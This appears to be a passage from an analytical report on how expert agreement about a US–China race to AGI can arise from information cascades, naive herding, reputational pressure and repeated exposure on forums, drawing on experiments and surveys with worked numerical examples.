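They also describe a possible real case. Growers in a New Mexico village began planting a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old variety. The share of growers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent by 1949 because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. This looks like a cascade collapsing, but the villagers may simply have learned from experience that they preferred the old corn.

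Other changes can stop a cascade from forming. The most obvious is for people to show their evidence, as diners would if they posted their hints on the restaurant door.

Another way to make a cascade less likely is for people to state probabilities instead of answering yes or no. If the first two analysts have favourable evidence, a third who also has favourable evidence will say 77 percent, and one with contrary evidence will say 60 percent. Both lean toward yes, but the fourth analyst can tell from the figure which kind of evidence the third had. The whole scale has to be fine-grained, however. If a think tank lets its authors choose only low, medium or high confidence, people with different evidence may all choose "high", and a cascade can still form. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that an extra option sometimes makes matters worse, as when people settle too soon on an attractive compromise.

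Abhijit Banerjee's 1992 model shows that people may copy each other even when they can answer on a continuous scale. They choose any number between 0 and 1, but gain only if it is exactly right. So nobody adjusts their answer slightly to reflect a small doubt, and everyone can end up choosing the same wrong number. Forecasters who win attention only by naming the exact year of a breakthrough would face a similar incentive.

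Very strong evidence can also correct a crowd's mistake. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that if someone may always turn up with evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of earlier answers, the crowd will eventually settle on the truth. That could take a very long time, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note that in practice nobody can tell extremely rare evidence from evidence that doesn't exist. Someone may have seen a secret Chinese budget for AGI, or proof that there isn't one, but that person probably can't publish it. Other analysts may also hold back because they don't know how much the people who spoke before them knew. For example, an analyst without a security clearance who disagrees with a former official may worry that the official has read something decisive.

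### What people do in experiments

In 1997 Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the best-known laboratory test. They secretly chose one of two urns, each holding three balls. Two of the three matched the urn's label, so a single draw pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. Students took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back, and announce their guess of the urn, earning money if they were right. In most rounds where the early guesses leaned far enough one way to justify ignoring a contrary draw, later students followed them.

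Hung and Plott (2001) replicated the experiment in *Information Cascades* and also found substantial cascades when they rewarded people for matching the others' answers, an incentive that professionals can face too.

Identical answers in an urn experiment don't prove that anyone ignored their own evidence, since everyone might have drawn balls that favoured the same urn. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, separated the two cases by collecting people's beliefs as well as their choices. Studies of experts have to do something similar, because a list of public positions can't show which experts would have taken the same position without hearing the others.

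Later evidence, including the experiments that Weizsäcker pooled, suggests that people follow others less than the theory predicts. When following others was the better choice, players in those experiments earned 53 percent of what they could have. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel reanalysed the data and confirmed that players departed from rational behaviour, but by significantly less than Weizsäcker had found.

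A little stubbornness is good for the group. Suppose everyone in the example with *p* at 0.6 insisted on 2-to-1 odds before going against their own evidence, like Weizsäcker's average player, and everyone knew this. A cascade would then need three more yeses than noes to begin, and it would be wrong 23 percent of the time instead of 37 percent. People who hold out are less likely to be right than if they had followed the others, but their answers give information to the people after them.

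These experiments only slightly ease the worry that AI strategy experts merely copy one another. Each player's private evidence was a ball they had just seen, whereas an analyst's private evidence about Beijing's intentions is often a vague impression that is easy to set aside.

### When people mistake followers for fresh evidence

Rational people in a cascade know that their agreement is weak evidence. After ten people in a row have said yes, they still give the claim only a 63 percent chance of being true, and they are right 63 percent of the time. Real crowds often seem much more confident than that.

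Eyster and Rabin (2010) explain this with a small change to the theory. They assume that people take each earlier choice as a sign of what that person privately knew, and forget that the person had also seen the choices before theirs. Someone who makes this mistake reads ten yeses as ten independent pieces of evidence, which gives odds of about 58 to 1, or a 98 percent probability. In the yes-or-no model, these naive people give the same answers as rational ones, so their cascades are also wrong 37 percent of the time, even though they feel almost certain.

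Eyster and Rabin prove that rational people can't often become nearly certain of a false claim, however they learn from one another. If a false claim starts at even odds, they will be 99 percent sure of it in at most about one case in 99.

Stating exact probabilities prevents rational cascades but not naive herding. Suppose six experts announce their probabilities in turn, starting from even odds. The first has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the claim. Each of the other five has separate evidence that halves the odds.

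| Speaker | Own evidence | Probability if everyone allows for copying | Probability if everyone takes earlier statements at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Multiplies the odds by 4 | 80% | 80% |
| Second | Halves the odds | 67% | 67% |
| Third | Halves the odds | 50% | 80% |
| Fourth | Halves the odds | 33% | 94% |
| Fifth | Halves the odds | 20% | 99.6% |
| Sixth | Halves the odds | 11% | 99.998% |

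The third expert counts the first expert's evidence twice, because the second expert's 67 percent already reflects it and the third multiplies the two statements together as if they were independent. The fourth expert counts it four times and the fifth eight times. Five of the six experts hold evidence against the claim, yet the group ends up virtually certain that it is true.

In Eyster and Rabin's main simulation, naive people became certain of the wrong answer about 11 percent of the time, although rational people with the same evidence would always have eventually reached the truth. By the tenth person, 99.7 percent of the naive groups already put the probability of a given answer above 95 percent or below 5 percent. *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”* (Sánchez Peña, 2026) has since repaired a gap in the proof that naive beliefs end in certainty, leaving the conclusion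 unchanged.

Eyster and Rabin argue that naive herding is compatible with the finding that people give too much weight to their own evidence. An analyst may give colleagues too little weight overall and still give the earliest ones far too much compared with the later ones.

The best direct evidence that people count shared information more than once comes from an experiment in Enke and Zimmermann's *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants were paid to estimate a hidden number accurately, using noisy estimates from four computers. In one round the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Some participants saw the first computer's 12 and reports from three intermediaries, each of whom had averaged that 12 with one of the other estimates, giving 10.5, 11 and 6. These participants knew how the intermediaries worked and could have recovered the original estimates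 with simple arithmetic. Someone who averaged the four numbers they saw would have answered 9.88 instead of 7.75, because the first computer's estimate was in all of them. Enke and Zimmermann compare that computer to a press agency whose stories reach readers through several newspapers.

They scored each person from 0, for correcting the double counting completely, to 1, for ignoring it. The median score was 0.68, compared with 0.05 among people who saw the four original estimates. Tripling the payments barely changed the median, and people didn't improve over ten rounds. By one estimate, only about 14 percent of participants came close to correcting the double counting. Double counting doesn't make every answer worse. In the round described above, the true number was 10, so those who double counted came closer.

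In a simpler version of the task, the median participant corrected for the overlap completely. People seem able to make this adjustment when they can easily see who relied on whom. This is harder in AI strategy, because an expert who has absorbed a view from a dozen posts and conversations usually has no record of where it came from.

### Whom people defer to about AI timelines

AI strategy experts have discussed this problem among themselves, mostly as it applies to timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a level such as AGI). Timelines matter to the race claim because a race to AGI is more urgent if AGI is close.

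*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* appeared in October 2022 as a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety. Its author suspected that few of the people who quoted a date had worked one out for themselves, and that most of the community's beliefs about timelines might come from about ten people. Readers who treated every quoted date as a separate judgement would then be too confident, and groups of friends could converge on a date for no good reason. The author gave no figures for this, so it was an insider's impression.

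The author's remedy was for people to say where their number came from. For instance, someone might say that they spent half an hour putting their own figures into somebody else's forecasting model, or that they just trusted a particular forecaster. Seeing how estimates depend on one another in this way might have helped Enke and Zimmermann's participants.

The post invited readers to fill in a short survey about whom they deferred to, and the results appeared on the forum in March 2023. Such a survey can identify the forecasters whose errors would spread furthest. Because the respondents were volunteers, it can't establish how common deference is, and it covers timelines, not China. One commenter proposed a more revealing design, in which researchers would ask people for their probability, show them another person's, and then ask again. A researcher could extend this by telling half of the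 participants that the other person relied on the same source they did. Those participants should change their probabilities much less than the rest, and if they don't, they are counting the same evidence twice.

Some of the replies defended deference, or at least tolerating it. One commenter wondered whether trust in particular people and groups might be more valuable than it looked. The commenter recalled asking around in 2018 and hearing from over a dozen people that AI was about to reach some new capability. They had heard it from clever people they trusted, a couple of whom had heard it from other clever people, and ultimately from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later.

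The people who repeated Hassabis's forecast were right to trust him, since he knew more than they did. But anyone who counted a dozen independent forecasts was mistaken, because the others were repeating his. The copying explains why so many people agreed, but it isn't evidence for or against his forecast.

Experts can also depend on other people's judgements by automatically rejecting them. Another commenter complained that people in AI safety reject whatever certain well-known sceptics say, and might even become more confident that AGI is near when one of those sceptics denies it. Similarly, an analyst who opposes every claim hawks make about China depends on the hawks as much as an analyst who repeats their claims.

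### Whether essays fit a model of bare answers

The original cascade model assumes that people see what others chose but not why. But AI strategy experts explain their reasons in long essays. If readers checked those reasons and added their own, mistaken agreement should not last, and the model would be largely irrelevant.

The forum users disagreed about how much reasons help. The post argued that being persuaded by an argument isn't deference, which means giving weight to what someone believes without engaging with their arguments. On this view, people can read widely and still form an independent impression, meaning what they would believe from their own evidence and reasoning before giving weight to what others think. A commenter replied that technical arguments often work as testimony. When someone gives technical reasons why AGI is a certain number of years away, listeners may think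 they are weighing the reasons when they are trusting the speaker. The speaker may also leave out the best objections.

Both are partly right. Someone who checks an argument closely can pass Goldman's test and add real support for that argument. But when two people have read the same essay, their independent impressions aren't independent of each other. If the essay contains a subtle mistake that both readers would miss, their agreement can't reveal it.

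The cascade model fits poorly when specialists debate Chinese policy documents that they can all read. It fits much better when a senator repeats that China is racing, or when a government commission endorses a crash programme without giving evidence about China, as the US-China commission did in 2024. Later readers see the endorsement but have to guess the reasons for it. A petition with hundreds of signatures gives them even less information, because signing is a yes-or-no choice and the signatories may know who signed before them.

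A rational cascade shouldn't hide what forecasters know about AGI timelines or other numerical questions, because someone who thinks AGI is slightly further off than everybody else does can name a slightly later date. Naive herding could still hide it, and seems the more likely danger among experts, who publish reasons and numbers but rarely record how much of a number came from somebody else. Rational cascades seem more likely among the officials and journalists who read their work.

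### Signs to look for

The order in which people spoke is the easiest thing to check. A reader can list when each expert first took a position on one part of the race claim and what that expert had probably read by then. If copying decided the outcome, groups that heard from different people first should often disagree, even with equally good evidence. With *p* at 0.6, two separate cascades would reach opposite answers 47 percent of the time. If two groups with little contact reached the same answer, the odds that it was right would rise from 1.71 to 1 to about 2.9 to 1, so a second independent group adds far more evidence than another hundred members of the first. A match between early and later statements is weak evidence of copying on its own, because the first people to speak may have been the first to find good evidence.

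Contrary evidence that people kept to themselves is a stronger sign of copying. In a cascade, experts hold private evidence that didn't affect what they said, and a reader can ask them for it. Suppose 40 analysts said yes to a claim because earlier analysts had, but in confidential interviews 24 of them turn out to have had evidence pointing to no and 16 to yes. If each analyst's evidence is independent and right 60 percent of the time, the probability that the claim is true falls from 63 percent to about 6 percent. Real experts would share many of their sources, so the fall should be smaller. Some might also have kept quiet to protect their careers, which is a different problem from sincerely deferring to others, so the interviewer should ask why they said yes as well as what they knew.

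If experts became surer of a claim as more colleagues endorsed it, but no new evidence was added to the ledger, they were probably herding naively. Naive herders treat endorsements from colleagues who are copying others as new evidence. Rational followers would have stayed about as sure as they were when the cascade began.

A sudden reversal after one public event suggests a rational cascade, provided the event was modest. A naive crowd that has reached 98 percent wouldn't change its view much in response to the same news. One could look for such reversals after the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. R1 was substantial evidence about what Chinese companies could build, so experts who changed their minds about the capability gap may just have been responding to that evidence. It was much weaker evidence that the Chinese state was pursuing AGI, especially if neither government had known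 much about DeepSeek's progress beforehand. If many experts reversed their view of the state's aims within days of the release, and could point to nothing else that had changed, their earlier agreement was probably based on very little evidence.

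## Test whether careers and reputation shape what experts say

People in an information cascade believe what they say, but those who follow the group to protect their reputations may not, because they could lose a job, a grant or an invitation by disagreeing openly.

### Why the second adviser copies the first

Scharfstein and Stein's model of investment managers also applies to two advisers who answer the same yes-or-no question in turn. Each adviser is either able or weak but doesn't know which. An able adviser receives useful evidence, while a weak one receives noise. Both care only about how able they will look to employers once the correct answer is known. Able advisers tend to receive the same evidence, so when one is wrong, the other often is too.

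Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be right, and each adviser has a 50 percent chance of being able. An able adviser's evidence points to the right answer 80 percent of the time, and a weak adviser's does so 50 percent of the time. The first adviser says yes, but the second adviser's evidence points to no. The table shows the probability that employers will later assign to the second adviser being able, if they take both answers at face value.

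| Outcome | Able advisers always see the same thing | Able advisers have independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both advisers are right | 65% | 62% |
| Both are wrong | 46% | 29% |
| Only the second is right | 53% | 62% |
| Only the second is wrong | 13% | 29% |
| Average if the second agrees | 56% | 45% |
| Average if the second disagrees | 33% | 45% |

The advisers' evidence conflicts, so the second adviser still thinks yes and no equally likely, and the averages give each the same weight.

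When able advisers see the same thing, being wrong together does little damage to their reputations, because two able people could have made the same mistake. Being wrong alone is much worse. Even being right alone earns less credit than being right together, since two able advisers would never have disagreed. The second adviser therefore agrees with the first. Employers who understand this learn nothing from the agreement and still put the chance that the second adviser is able at 50 percent, but dissent would lower it to 33 percent.

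When the advisers' evidence is independent, employers judge the second adviser only by whether the answer was right. Agreeing and disagreeing with the first adviser then lead to the same average reputation, so the second adviser gains nothing by copying. But Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this holds only if yes and no start out equally likely. If yes started with a 60 percent probability, the two conflicting pieces of evidence would cancel out and leave it at 60 percent. Agreeing would then lead to an average reputation of 48 percent, and disagreeing to 42 percent.

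In the model, employers also eventually learn the truth. In reality, they may not learn for many years whether China's leaders were trying to reach AGI first, and until then they can judge an adviser only by whether colleagues agree. In the example, an adviser who agreed would look 60 percent likely to be able, and one who disagreed 33 percent. Even with independent evidence, the figures would be 54 and 45 percent, because able people are right more often and so agree more often. Concern for reputation should therefore distort statements about China's intentions more than statements about the capability gap, which new tests measure every few months.

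### When standing out pays

Advisers who already have a good idea of their own ability may gain by disagreeing. Ottaviani and Sørensen discuss models of this kind by Brett Trueman and by Christopher Avery and Judith Chevalier. In the example where able advisers see the same thing, advisers with private reasons to put their own chance of being able above two-thirds do better by contradicting the first adviser, because dissent shows confidence. If the advisers' evidence is independent, the threshold falls to about 55 percent. Some less talented advisers then dissent too, to look talented, and the public argument exaggerates how much people really disagree.

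Employers may also reward people for departing from the consensus in only one direction. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik compared the careers of stock analysts who forecast company earnings. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move to better jobs. When an analyst's own firm had helped to sell the shares, accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more. A think tank whose funders value warnings about China could likewise reward alarm, and its analysts might then compete to sound the most alarmed.

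### How repetition can make a danger seem likelier

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein used it to explain what they called an availability cascade. As people repeat a description of a danger, it becomes easier to call to mind, so more people think it likely and talk about it. Doubters keep quiet because they don't want to seem ignorant or uncaring, so others hear even fewer reasons for doubt. One of their examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste, where they argue that public alarm in the late 1970s went beyond the evidence of harm.

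An availability cascade changes what people privately believe as well as what they say. An anonymous survey taken late in the cascade could therefore find sincere and widespread belief, even though people came to hold it partly because doubters kept quiet.

*Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024) reports on interviews with American foreign policy professionals. Several complained that colleagues treated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as imminent with little hard evidence, and one said that many people believed there was a date for it. Another had heard that it was inconvenient to deny that war would come in 2027, because the armed forces needed changes immediately. A third recalled a campaign against buying Chinese railcars on the grounds that they could be used for spying. An expert could say that spying was unlikely but couldn't rule it out, so the warning was hard to rebut. People who doubt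 that China has a secret AGI programme face the same difficulty.

These accounts come from people who thought others were exaggerating. They show how such a belief could spread, but not that it was wrong.

### What professionals say with and without their names

Michael Cerny of Harvard and Rory Truex of Princeton also ran a survey between August and October 2023. They emailed 7,841 people listed by 102 American think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, and 495 took part, a response rate of about 6 percent. They told a randomly chosen group of respondents that their answers were anonymous and asked the rest to type in their names, which only the researchers would see. They then interviewed 55 professionals, most of whom had expertise in East Asia.

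About 86 percent of the survey respondents had an unfavourable opinion of China, but their anonymous answers to Cerny and Truex were much more divided on what to do about it. After weighting for the political make-up of the Washington area, 34 percent agreed that the United States must act rapidly to contain China, and 43 percent disagreed. Only 28 percent thought that engagement (the earlier policy of building economic and diplomatic ties) had failed in the long run. But 57 percent would have American forces defend Taiwan, and 93 percent opposed declaring a new Cold War. One interviewee said the community agreed on the diagnosis but not on the prescription. Eric Sayers of the American Enterprise Institute made a similar point to The Wire China, arguing that years of dispute over investment rules, Huawei and TikTok are evidence against groupthink.

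About 22 percent of respondents to the survey also said that they or their colleagues had at some point experienced social pressure to express certain views on China policy. Because the question included colleagues and pressure in any direction, this figure doesn't measure how many respondents had themselves felt pressure to sound hawkish. Of the 75 who described what had happened, 60 described pressure to be more hawkish or more critical of China. If the same proportion applies to those who gave no details, about 17 percent of respondents had this kind of pressure in mind. The figure of roughly a quarter in the paper's abstract is too high.

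Respondents in the most dovish quarter reported pressure most often (34 percent, compared with 16 percent in the most hawkish quarter). This could mean that people face penalties for speaking against the prevailing view, or that people who lose arguments are more likely to remember the experience as pressure.

Cerny and Truex had predicted that asking for names would make people sound more hawkish. Across the whole sample, it made little or no difference. Among the 108 who reported pressure, those who gave their names were more hawkish by a quarter to half a point on several five-point questions, including those on containing China and defending Taiwan. That result is suggestive, but there are good reasons for caution:

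- Cerny and Truex had not planned this comparison in advance, and splitting 108 people into two groups leaves few in each.
- The question about pressure came at the end, so giving a name could have affected who admitted to it.
- People asked for their names quit the survey more often, especially those with favourable views of China.

Cerny and Truex argue that these departures would tend to hide an effect of naming. The departures could also make naming appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose each group starts with five people who rate the Chinese threat at 4 and five who rate it at 6, for an average of 5. If two people who answered 4 drop out of the named group and nobody drops out of the other, the named group's average rises to 5.25 although nobody has changed their answer.

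The lack of an overall effect isn't strong evidence that experts speak freely, either, because respondents gave their names to two academics who couldn't fire them or keep them out of the next administration.

In the interviews, Cerny and Truex found that direct censorship was unusual and that most people felt able to speak their minds. Far more often, people adjusted their language, which Cerny and Truex call "discourse mirroring". They would first acknowledge that China was a serious challenge, so that hawkish listeners would take them seriously, and then make a more moderate case. Some avoided the word "engagement". One interviewee estimated that colleagues sounded about two points more hawkish on a ten-point scale than they were, and called this "hawkflation", but thought they rarely misrepresented their views on specific issues. When reading a report by someone who adjusts their language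 this way, it makes sense to give more weight to the specific findings than to the opening remarks about the threat.

Interviewees often raised career worries, particularly younger people and those who hoped to work in government. But in the survey, people in the middle of their careers reported the most pressure, and senior respondents rated China less favourably when they had to give their names. Cerny and Truex suspect that the survey may have missed an effect on junior people because of who enters and stays in the field.

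The researchers also disclose that they are Democrats, that others associate them with less confrontational views on China, and that 73 percent of their respondents leaned Democratic. A different sample or different interviewers might have produced fewer complaints about hawks.

### Whether experts misjudge one another

If many people exaggerate in public, their colleagues may take the exaggeration for sincere belief. Cerny and Truex suspect that this has caused pluralistic ignorance, where most members of a group misjudge what most others privately believe. They didn't ask respondents to guess their colleagues' views, so they couldn't confirm this.

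Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, did collect guesses of this kind, though about the public. They used surveys of 4,852 foreign policy leaders and 13,687 members of the American public, conducted between 2004 and 2024. The leaders consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. To explain such errors, Kertzer and colleagues use a simple model:

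**guess about a group = D × own view + (1 − D) × stereotype of the group**

D runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar to the group a person feels. Suppose an analyst rates the Chinese threat at 4 out of 10 and has a stereotype that Washington experts rate it at 8. The analyst will guess that they rate it at 7 if D is 0.25, but at 5 if D is 0.75.

A regional specialist who feels like an outsider in Washington may therefore imagine more hawks there than there are. But among close colleagues, experts are more likely to assume that others share their views, and hawks can make this mistake as easily as doves.

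### Differences between policymakers and specialists

Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, looked for differences between kinds of experts. In December 2022, they asked 1,270 American foreign policy experts whether China's Belt and Road Initiative threatened American interests. The initiative finances ports, railways and other infrastructure worldwide, and critics fear that it gives Beijing political and military influence. The experts included 255 people who had held senior government posts under Presidents George W. Bush, Obama or Trump, 231 think-tank researchers and 789 academics. (The article's figures for these groups add up to 1,275, not 1,270.) The experts and 1,931 members of the public answered on a scale from 0 to 6.

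The policymakers saw a greater threat than everyone else, by 0.8 to 1.1 points. Think-tank researchers, academics and the public were on average close to neutral. Republicans saw more of a threat than Democrats in every group, with a gap of a full point among policymakers. Security specialists were more worried than other experts, by about half a point among think-tank researchers. East Asia specialists were less worried than others, by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

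Lin and Ralston conclude that the supposed American consensus on China is overstated. Their results support this for the Belt and Road Initiative, but they don't show that careers caused the differences between groups. They emphasise training, because security experts tend to think in terms of great-power conflict and regional experts in terms of local politics. Policymakers may also have seen secret evidence, or government may attract people who worry more about foreign threats. The averages also don't show which group is right. East Asia specialists may know more about China, or they may focus so closely on its domestic politics that they miss the wider consequences.

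Because of these differences, the result of counting expert opinions on AI could depend on which experts are chosen. A panel of former officials and security specialists would probably sound more alarmed than a panel of regional specialists, even if every member was completely honest.

Lin and Ralston also tested whether experts would respond to reassuring messages. Some respondents read a statement in which China's foreign minister said Beijing was waiving and restructuring African countries' debts. Think-tank researchers who read it rated the threat half a point lower than those who read no such statement. They were evidently still open to new information, although they might have been more guarded in public. None of the messages reassured policymakers, and one that appealed to fairness made them slightly more worried.

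Neither study included questions about AI. Lin and Ralston's survey went out within weeks of ChatGPT's release, before most of the debate about AGI. An expert may be more or less worried about Chinese AI than about Chinese railways, so the studies can't show how many experts privately doubt the race claim.

The political climate has also changed since Cerny and Truex carried out their survey, so sounding hawkish may now bring smaller rewards. Drezner (2026) writes that Trump has criticised China noticeably less since starting the war with Iran. Gallup found that the share of Americans with a favourable view of China rose by 19 points between 2023 and 2026, according to Responsible Statecraft.

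### Pressure to play the threat down

Some of Cerny and Truex's respondents felt pressure in the opposite direction. One described an unwritten expectation in international development work that people would support cooperation with China on health and climate. Two felt pressure to moderate their positions for fear of being considered racist towards Chinese Americans. Interviewees also recalled that hawks were the outsiders when Washington favoured free trade with China. One hawk complained of pressure to conform to one of two rival groups.

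AI organisations could put similar pressure on their staff. At a group that campaigns for an AI treaty between the United States and China, an analyst who concluded that Beijing would cheat might find it hard to say so. A chipmaker that wants to sell to China could put the same kind of pressure on its analysts, just as companies that benefit from talk of a race have reason to promote it. An expert who denies the race claim may worry as much about their reputation as one who asserts it, so readers should check what each would lose by changing their mind.

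The pressure may be stronger in China. Truex said at a public event that Chinese colleagues expected a similar study there to find the same effect "on steroids", with experts feeling obliged to sound tough on the United States. They doubted that anyone could carry out such a study, because people would be afraid to answer. A Chinese scholar's public call to beat America to AGI is therefore weak evidence of the scholar's own views, and even weaker evidence of the government's plans.

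### How to compare signed and anonymous answers

The test should use one precise question, such as how likely it is that China's leaders have made it a funded priority to reach AGI before the United States. The organiser randomly assigns experts either to answer anonymously or to sign answers that the organiser will publish. Publication matters because employers, funders and officials, who can help or harm a career, can then see the signed answers.

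To avoid the uneven dropout in Cerny and Truex's survey, the organiser should ask all the experts to agree to sign their answers before randomly assigning them to groups. The most nervous experts will refuse, so the result will probably understate the pressure, but the two groups will be comparable. It also helps to include a question that doesn't affect anyone's reputation, such as next year's growth in Chinese electricity generation. If signing changes those answers too, people may simply be taking more care when their names are attached.

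Detecting small effects requires many participants. If answers vary with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, 48 experts in each group give a margin of error of about 10 points on the difference between groups. Cutting the margin to 5 points takes about 190 experts in each group.

In a small field, leaving out names may not protect anyone, because an employer and a job title are often enough to identify a person. A coin toss can help if the question is yes or no. Everyone tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 65 out of 100 people say yes, about 50 of them said it because their coin landed heads. The other 15 come from the 50 or so who answered truthfully, so roughly 30 percent of the group agrees with the claim. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes was sincere, but anyone who says no must mean it. If doubting the claim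 is more likely to hurt someone's career or reputation than agreeing with it, heads should mean no instead. This method is less precise than asking directly, with a margin of error of about 19 points for 100 people.

Everyone should also guess the average answer of the anonymous group, perhaps with a small prize for the closest guess. Some possible results would be:

| Signed average | Anonymous average | Average guess | Likely explanation |
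|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 70% | Experts exaggerate in public and believe one another's exaggerations |
| 70% | 50% | 50% | Experts exaggerate in public, but everyone knows it |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | Experts answer honestly, but a few prominent voices make the group seem more convinced than it is |
| 50% | 70% | 50% | Experts play the claim down in public, and their colleagues are fooled |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | Experts mean what they say |

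The third result is quite plausible. Cerny and Truex's interviewees most often mentioned two hawks, the former congressman Mike Gallagher and the former Trump official Matthew Pottinger, whose policy ideas were far from typical of the people surveyed. The last result would mean that experts don't exaggerate much in public, but they can sincerely share a view because of good evidence, a cascade or one-sided discussion.

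Without a survey, a reader can compare the views of experts who hope to join the next administration with those of experts near retirement, or compare what one person wrote before and after leaving government. The first comparison is rough because older experts formed their views in a different period, and the second because people learn things in office.

A measured gap between signed and anonymous answers helps a reader decide how much weight to give public statements. Take again an analyst who is right 80 percent of the time about whether a rival has an AGI programme, so that an honest yes has a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose that analysts who privately doubt it still say yes 40 percent of the time. They would say yes in 88 percent of cases where the programme exists and in 52 percent of cases where it doesn't, so the ratio falls to 1.7. A reader who started at 25 percent should move to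 36 percent on hearing a yes, rather than 57 percent.

A public no keeps its full weight as evidence, with a ratio of 4 against the claim, because only analysts who doubt the claim would say no. If analysts could instead win attention or funding by denying the claim, some analysts who believe it would also say no, and a public yes would keep its full weight instead.

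## Examine how forums, conferences and social media repeat and select views

Forums, conferences and social media affect which opinions a reader hears and how often. Some experts have far more readers than others, some speak at larger conferences, and some repeat the same point every week. As a result, experts don't influence one another equally, even when they all say exactly what they believe.

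### How repetition gives some people extra weight

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of repeated exchange. Everyone starts with an opinion, expressed as a number. In each round, they replace it with a weighted average of their own opinion and those of the people they listen to, using the same weights every time.

Suppose three analysts estimate the probability that China's leaders have made it a funded priority to reach AGI first. A starts at 0.8, B at 0.4 and C at 0.3. A gives their own estimate a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. B and C each give A's estimate a weight of 0.5 and their own 0.5.

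| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Eventually | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The simple mean of their starting opinions is 0.50, but they settle near 0.67. To see why, let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares that the three starting opinions contribute to the final one. Each person's share equals the weight that every listener gives them, multiplied by that listener's own share:

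**a = 0.8a + 0.5b + 0.5c**

**b = 0.1a + 0.5b**

**c = 0.1a + 0.5c**

The last two lines imply that *b* and *c* are each one-fifth of *a*. The shares add up to 1, so A contributes 5/7 of the final opinion, or about 71 percent, and B and C contribute 1/7 each.

After one round, A's starting opinion makes up 50 percent of B's view. After two rounds it makes up 65 percent, although A has found no new evidence about China. B hears A's original opinion again and treats it as new information. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias" in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*. It is correlation neglect in a continuing conversation, and it gives well-connected people more influence than their accuracy justifies.

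A might deserve this influence. If the three analysts' errors are independent and A's average squared error is one-fifth of B's or C's, the best weight for A is 71 percent. But if all three are equally accurate, the effective number of independent judgements is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, which is about 1.8 instead of 3. Adding members wouldn't help much, because if A divided the same 0.2 among 100 people who all behaved like B, A would still contribute 71 percent and the effective number would stay below 2. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that groups combine information better when influence is more equal.

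Averaging alone can't move a group beyond its most extreme member, because an average lies between the highest and lowest numbers in it. These analysts could never reach 0.9 by averaging. If a real group did, its members must also have done something else, such as finding new arguments or multiplying one another's odds as if they were independent. Averaging also doesn't always make a group more extreme. If A had started at 0.3 and C at 0.8, the group would have settled near 0.39.

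### Whether people really average like this

Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, tested the model with students in groups of four. Each student received a noisy clue about a hidden number, then exchanged estimates for 16 rounds and earned money for accuracy. The students could see a map of who heard whom. In one arrangement, everyone heard the first student, and the third and fourth students each had two listeners. The fourth student's listeners included the first, which should have given the fourth almost twice the influence of the third.

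| Student | Number of others who heard them | Predicted influence | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 38% | 36% |
| Second | 1 | 7% | 7% |
| Third | 2 | 19% | 22% |
| Fourth | 2 | 36% | 34% |

The predictions came close, although no group agreed completely. A little-known analyst read by one famous writer may therefore influence a field more than an analyst with a much larger audience.

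Other evidence is less favourable to the model. Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012), in *Influential listeners*, found that people also gained influence by listening to many others. But when Brandts and colleagues repeated the test with the same network, they again got results closer to persuasion bias. Page (2020), in *An indirect test of the persuasion bias*, tested the further prediction that people's opinions on many issues will eventually fall along a single left-right line, and found that French voters' opinions did not.

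The most useful counterexample is *Treasure Hunt* (2015), by Mobius, Phan and Szeidl. They gave 789 university students suggested answers to three questions, 55 percent of which were correct, and encouraged them to talk to each other for four days. The students ended with 61 percent of their answers correct and showed no sign of double counting, probably because they passed on the name of whoever had received each suggestion. Information also travelled only two steps from its source, so the students had little to keep track of. Mobius and colleagues suspect that double counting is worse on subjects people discuss a lot, and AI rivalry with China is such a subject.

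### Forums

Forums such as LessWrong let readers vote on posts and comments and usually show high-scoring ones more prominently, so a small early lead can grow. Suppose two equally good posts about China appear on the same morning, and one moves into first place after getting an extra vote from the author's friend. If 70 percent of 1,000 visitors read the top post, 30 percent read the other, and one reader in ten votes for what they read, the top post receives 70 votes and the other receives 30, entirely because of their positions on the page.

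Seeing a score can also change how people vote. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a large experiment on a social news site, giving randomly chosen comments an initial up-vote or down-vote and leaving the rest alone. The up-vote made later positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised final scores by an average of 25 percent. The down-vote had no lasting effect on average. Taylor's blog post about the experiment, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), explains that some users followed the negative vote and others corrected it, so the effects cancelled out.

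The experiment gave a head start to comments chosen at random, so the difference can't be due to better comments earning higher scores. Taylor adds that the early votes attracted more voters but didn't seem to attract a different kind, which suggests that the votes changed how at least some people judged the comments.

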